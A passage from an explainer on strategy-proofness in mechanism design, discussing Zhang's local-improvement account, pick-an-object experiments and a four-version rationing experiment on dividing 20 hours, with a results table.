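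In general, raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is b, and the bidder then gains v − b. So if a bid is too low, the next one up is better, and if it is too high, the next one down is better. A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid will reach the dominant bid from any starting point. Zhang calls a mechanism with this property local improvement solvable and shows that many standard mechanisms have it, including deferred acceptance and top trading cycles if every swap of two adjacent entries in a list could matter.

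On a live clock, a bidder faces this comparison at each price, choosing whether to quit now or stay one more step. A passive clock displays the same steps after bidders have submitted their bids. Zhang therefore predicts that both clocks will help, which matches the Berlin results.

Two other examples show how this idea differs from Li's. Suppose two people each pick a number from 0 to 9, and each receives their own number plus ten times the other's. A player who raises their number by one always earns one more, so picking 9 is strictly dominant and easy to find. Yet it is not obviously dominant, because picking 9 might earn only 9 while picking 0 might earn 90. In a Sudoku puzzle with a prize for the right solution, entering the solution is obviously dominant because nothing is uncertain. But the solution is hard to find, and someone with two wrong cells gains nothing by correcting just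 one.

Zhang also discusses an experiment by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov with "pick-an-object" mechanisms, in which participants choose a favourite from a menu and choose again from a smaller menu if they cannot keep it. These mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof, but participants compare only a few objects at a time. Under top trading cycles, truthful play rose from 35 per cent with lists to 55 per cent in one setting and from 56 to 67 per cent in another. In a serial dictatorship, it rose from 72 to 75 per cent, but the change was not significant. Taking turns, as in Li's experiment, raised it to 98 per cent. Obviousness therefore seems to increase truthful play beyond the effect of comparing fewer objects, at least in the serial dictatorship.

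Rewording the rules without changing the task has had mixed results. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* proposes telling participants that other people's reports determine which options they can get, and that their own report gets them the best of those options. A similar description by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas made no difference in a second-price auction but increased truthful play in median voting.

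Zhang's account doesn't explain all of the evidence. People who watch a passive clock may be learning from feedback rather than comparing neighbouring bids, and the experiment can't separate the two. The account also doesn't explain why seeing rivals quit helps so much, since that information is irrelevant when values are private, or why people without a clock overbid more often than they underbid.

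### Four ways to divide 20 hours

Brown, Stephenson and Velez ran four versions of the rationing experiment, in which two people divide 20 hours of work, with 160 subjects in all. The ideals and intended divisions were the same in each version.

- **Direct:** both people report an ideal at the same time.
- **Sequential:** one person reports, and the other sees the report before answering.
- **Step by step:** both start with 10 hours and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one wants more and the other less, their hours move apart by one at each step until somebody stops.
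- **Live feedback:** both report as in the direct version, but until time runs out they can see each other's tentative reports and the resulting payoffs, and can revise their own.

The step-by-step version is obviously strategy-proof. A person moving towards their ideal can stop at any time, so at worst they stay where they are, and stopping early offers nothing better. In the sequential version, the first person has no dominant action, but every perfect equilibrium leads to the intended division.

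| | Direct | Sequential | Step by step | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 52 | 38 | 46 | 24 |
| Pairs with the intended division | 49% | 54% | 44% | 74% |
| When it was 10 hours each | 83% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| When it was unequal | 32% | 48% | 30% | 65% |
| Play consistent with the true ideal | 35% | 35% (first), 37% (second) | 46% | 50% |
| Best responses | 71% | 61% (first), 86% (second) | 62% | 88% |

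Live feedback raised the share of intended divisions by 25 percentage points over the direct version (p < 0.001). The sequential version gained about 5 points, and the step-by-step version lost about 5, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

#### Why the obvious version did not help

Subjects in the step-by-step version followed the dominant strategy more often than those in the direct version, but they reached the intended division no more often. Brown, Stephenson and Velez give two reasons for this.

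Mistakes add up over a series of decisions. When the ideals were 4 and 16, each person had to make seven correct decisions in a row. Subjects moving towards their ideal continued in 93 to 97 per cent of decisions. But only 57 per cent of opening requests were correct, 61 per cent of subjects who reached their ideal stopped there, and 28 per cent of those moving away from it after the opening request stopped. None of the 46 pairs with ideals of 4 and 16 made every decision correctly, though nine still ended up with the intended division.

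The other reason is that the step-by-step version often removes the equilibria in which dominated reports still lead to the right division. Suppose the ideals are 13 and 3, so that the intended division is 13 and 7. In the direct version, if the first person reports 13, the second gets 7 hours from any report between 0 and 7, although only a report of 3 is dominant. In the step-by-step version, the second person must ask for 9 hours and then choose to continue at 9 and again at 8. Someone who plans to go on to 5 instead of 3 will still get 7 hours, but only by making the same choices as a person who follows the dominant strategy. Stopping at 9 or 8 changes the division.

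#### Why live feedback helped

With live feedback, subjects didn't have to guess what their partner would do. Tentative reports predicted final ones well, and 88 per cent of final reports were best responses, about the same share as among second movers in the sequential version.

Subjects with live feedback also had more reason to choose the truth in particular. A second mover sees one fixed report, and several replies to it are usually equally good. With live feedback, the partner's tentative report kept changing, and only the true ideal was always optimal. In 73 per cent of cases, no other report was optimal against everything the subject had seen, compared with 13 per cent for second movers. Subjects could thus see that a dominated report would sometimes do worse, even though the tentative reports were not binding.

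More truthful reporting led pairs to the intended division more often because the rationing rule is non-bossy. If one person reports truthfully and the other plays a best response, the pair always reaches the intended division.

The evidence for live feedback comes from only 24 subjects in two sessions. The step-by-step sessions also took place in 2021, almost four years after the others, so differences between the groups of subjects could explain some of the gap between versions.

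Feedback may also help only when participants have no reason to collude. In the rationing game, no pair can improve on the intended division for both people, but two beginners in Repullo's example both earn more if both claim to be experts. Seeing each other's tentative reports would assure each beginner that the other was about to make the same claim and that nobody would leave a blank. In the second-price auction, Carla would see that Dan was bidding more than her value, and would know that she would lose nothing by bidding 0.
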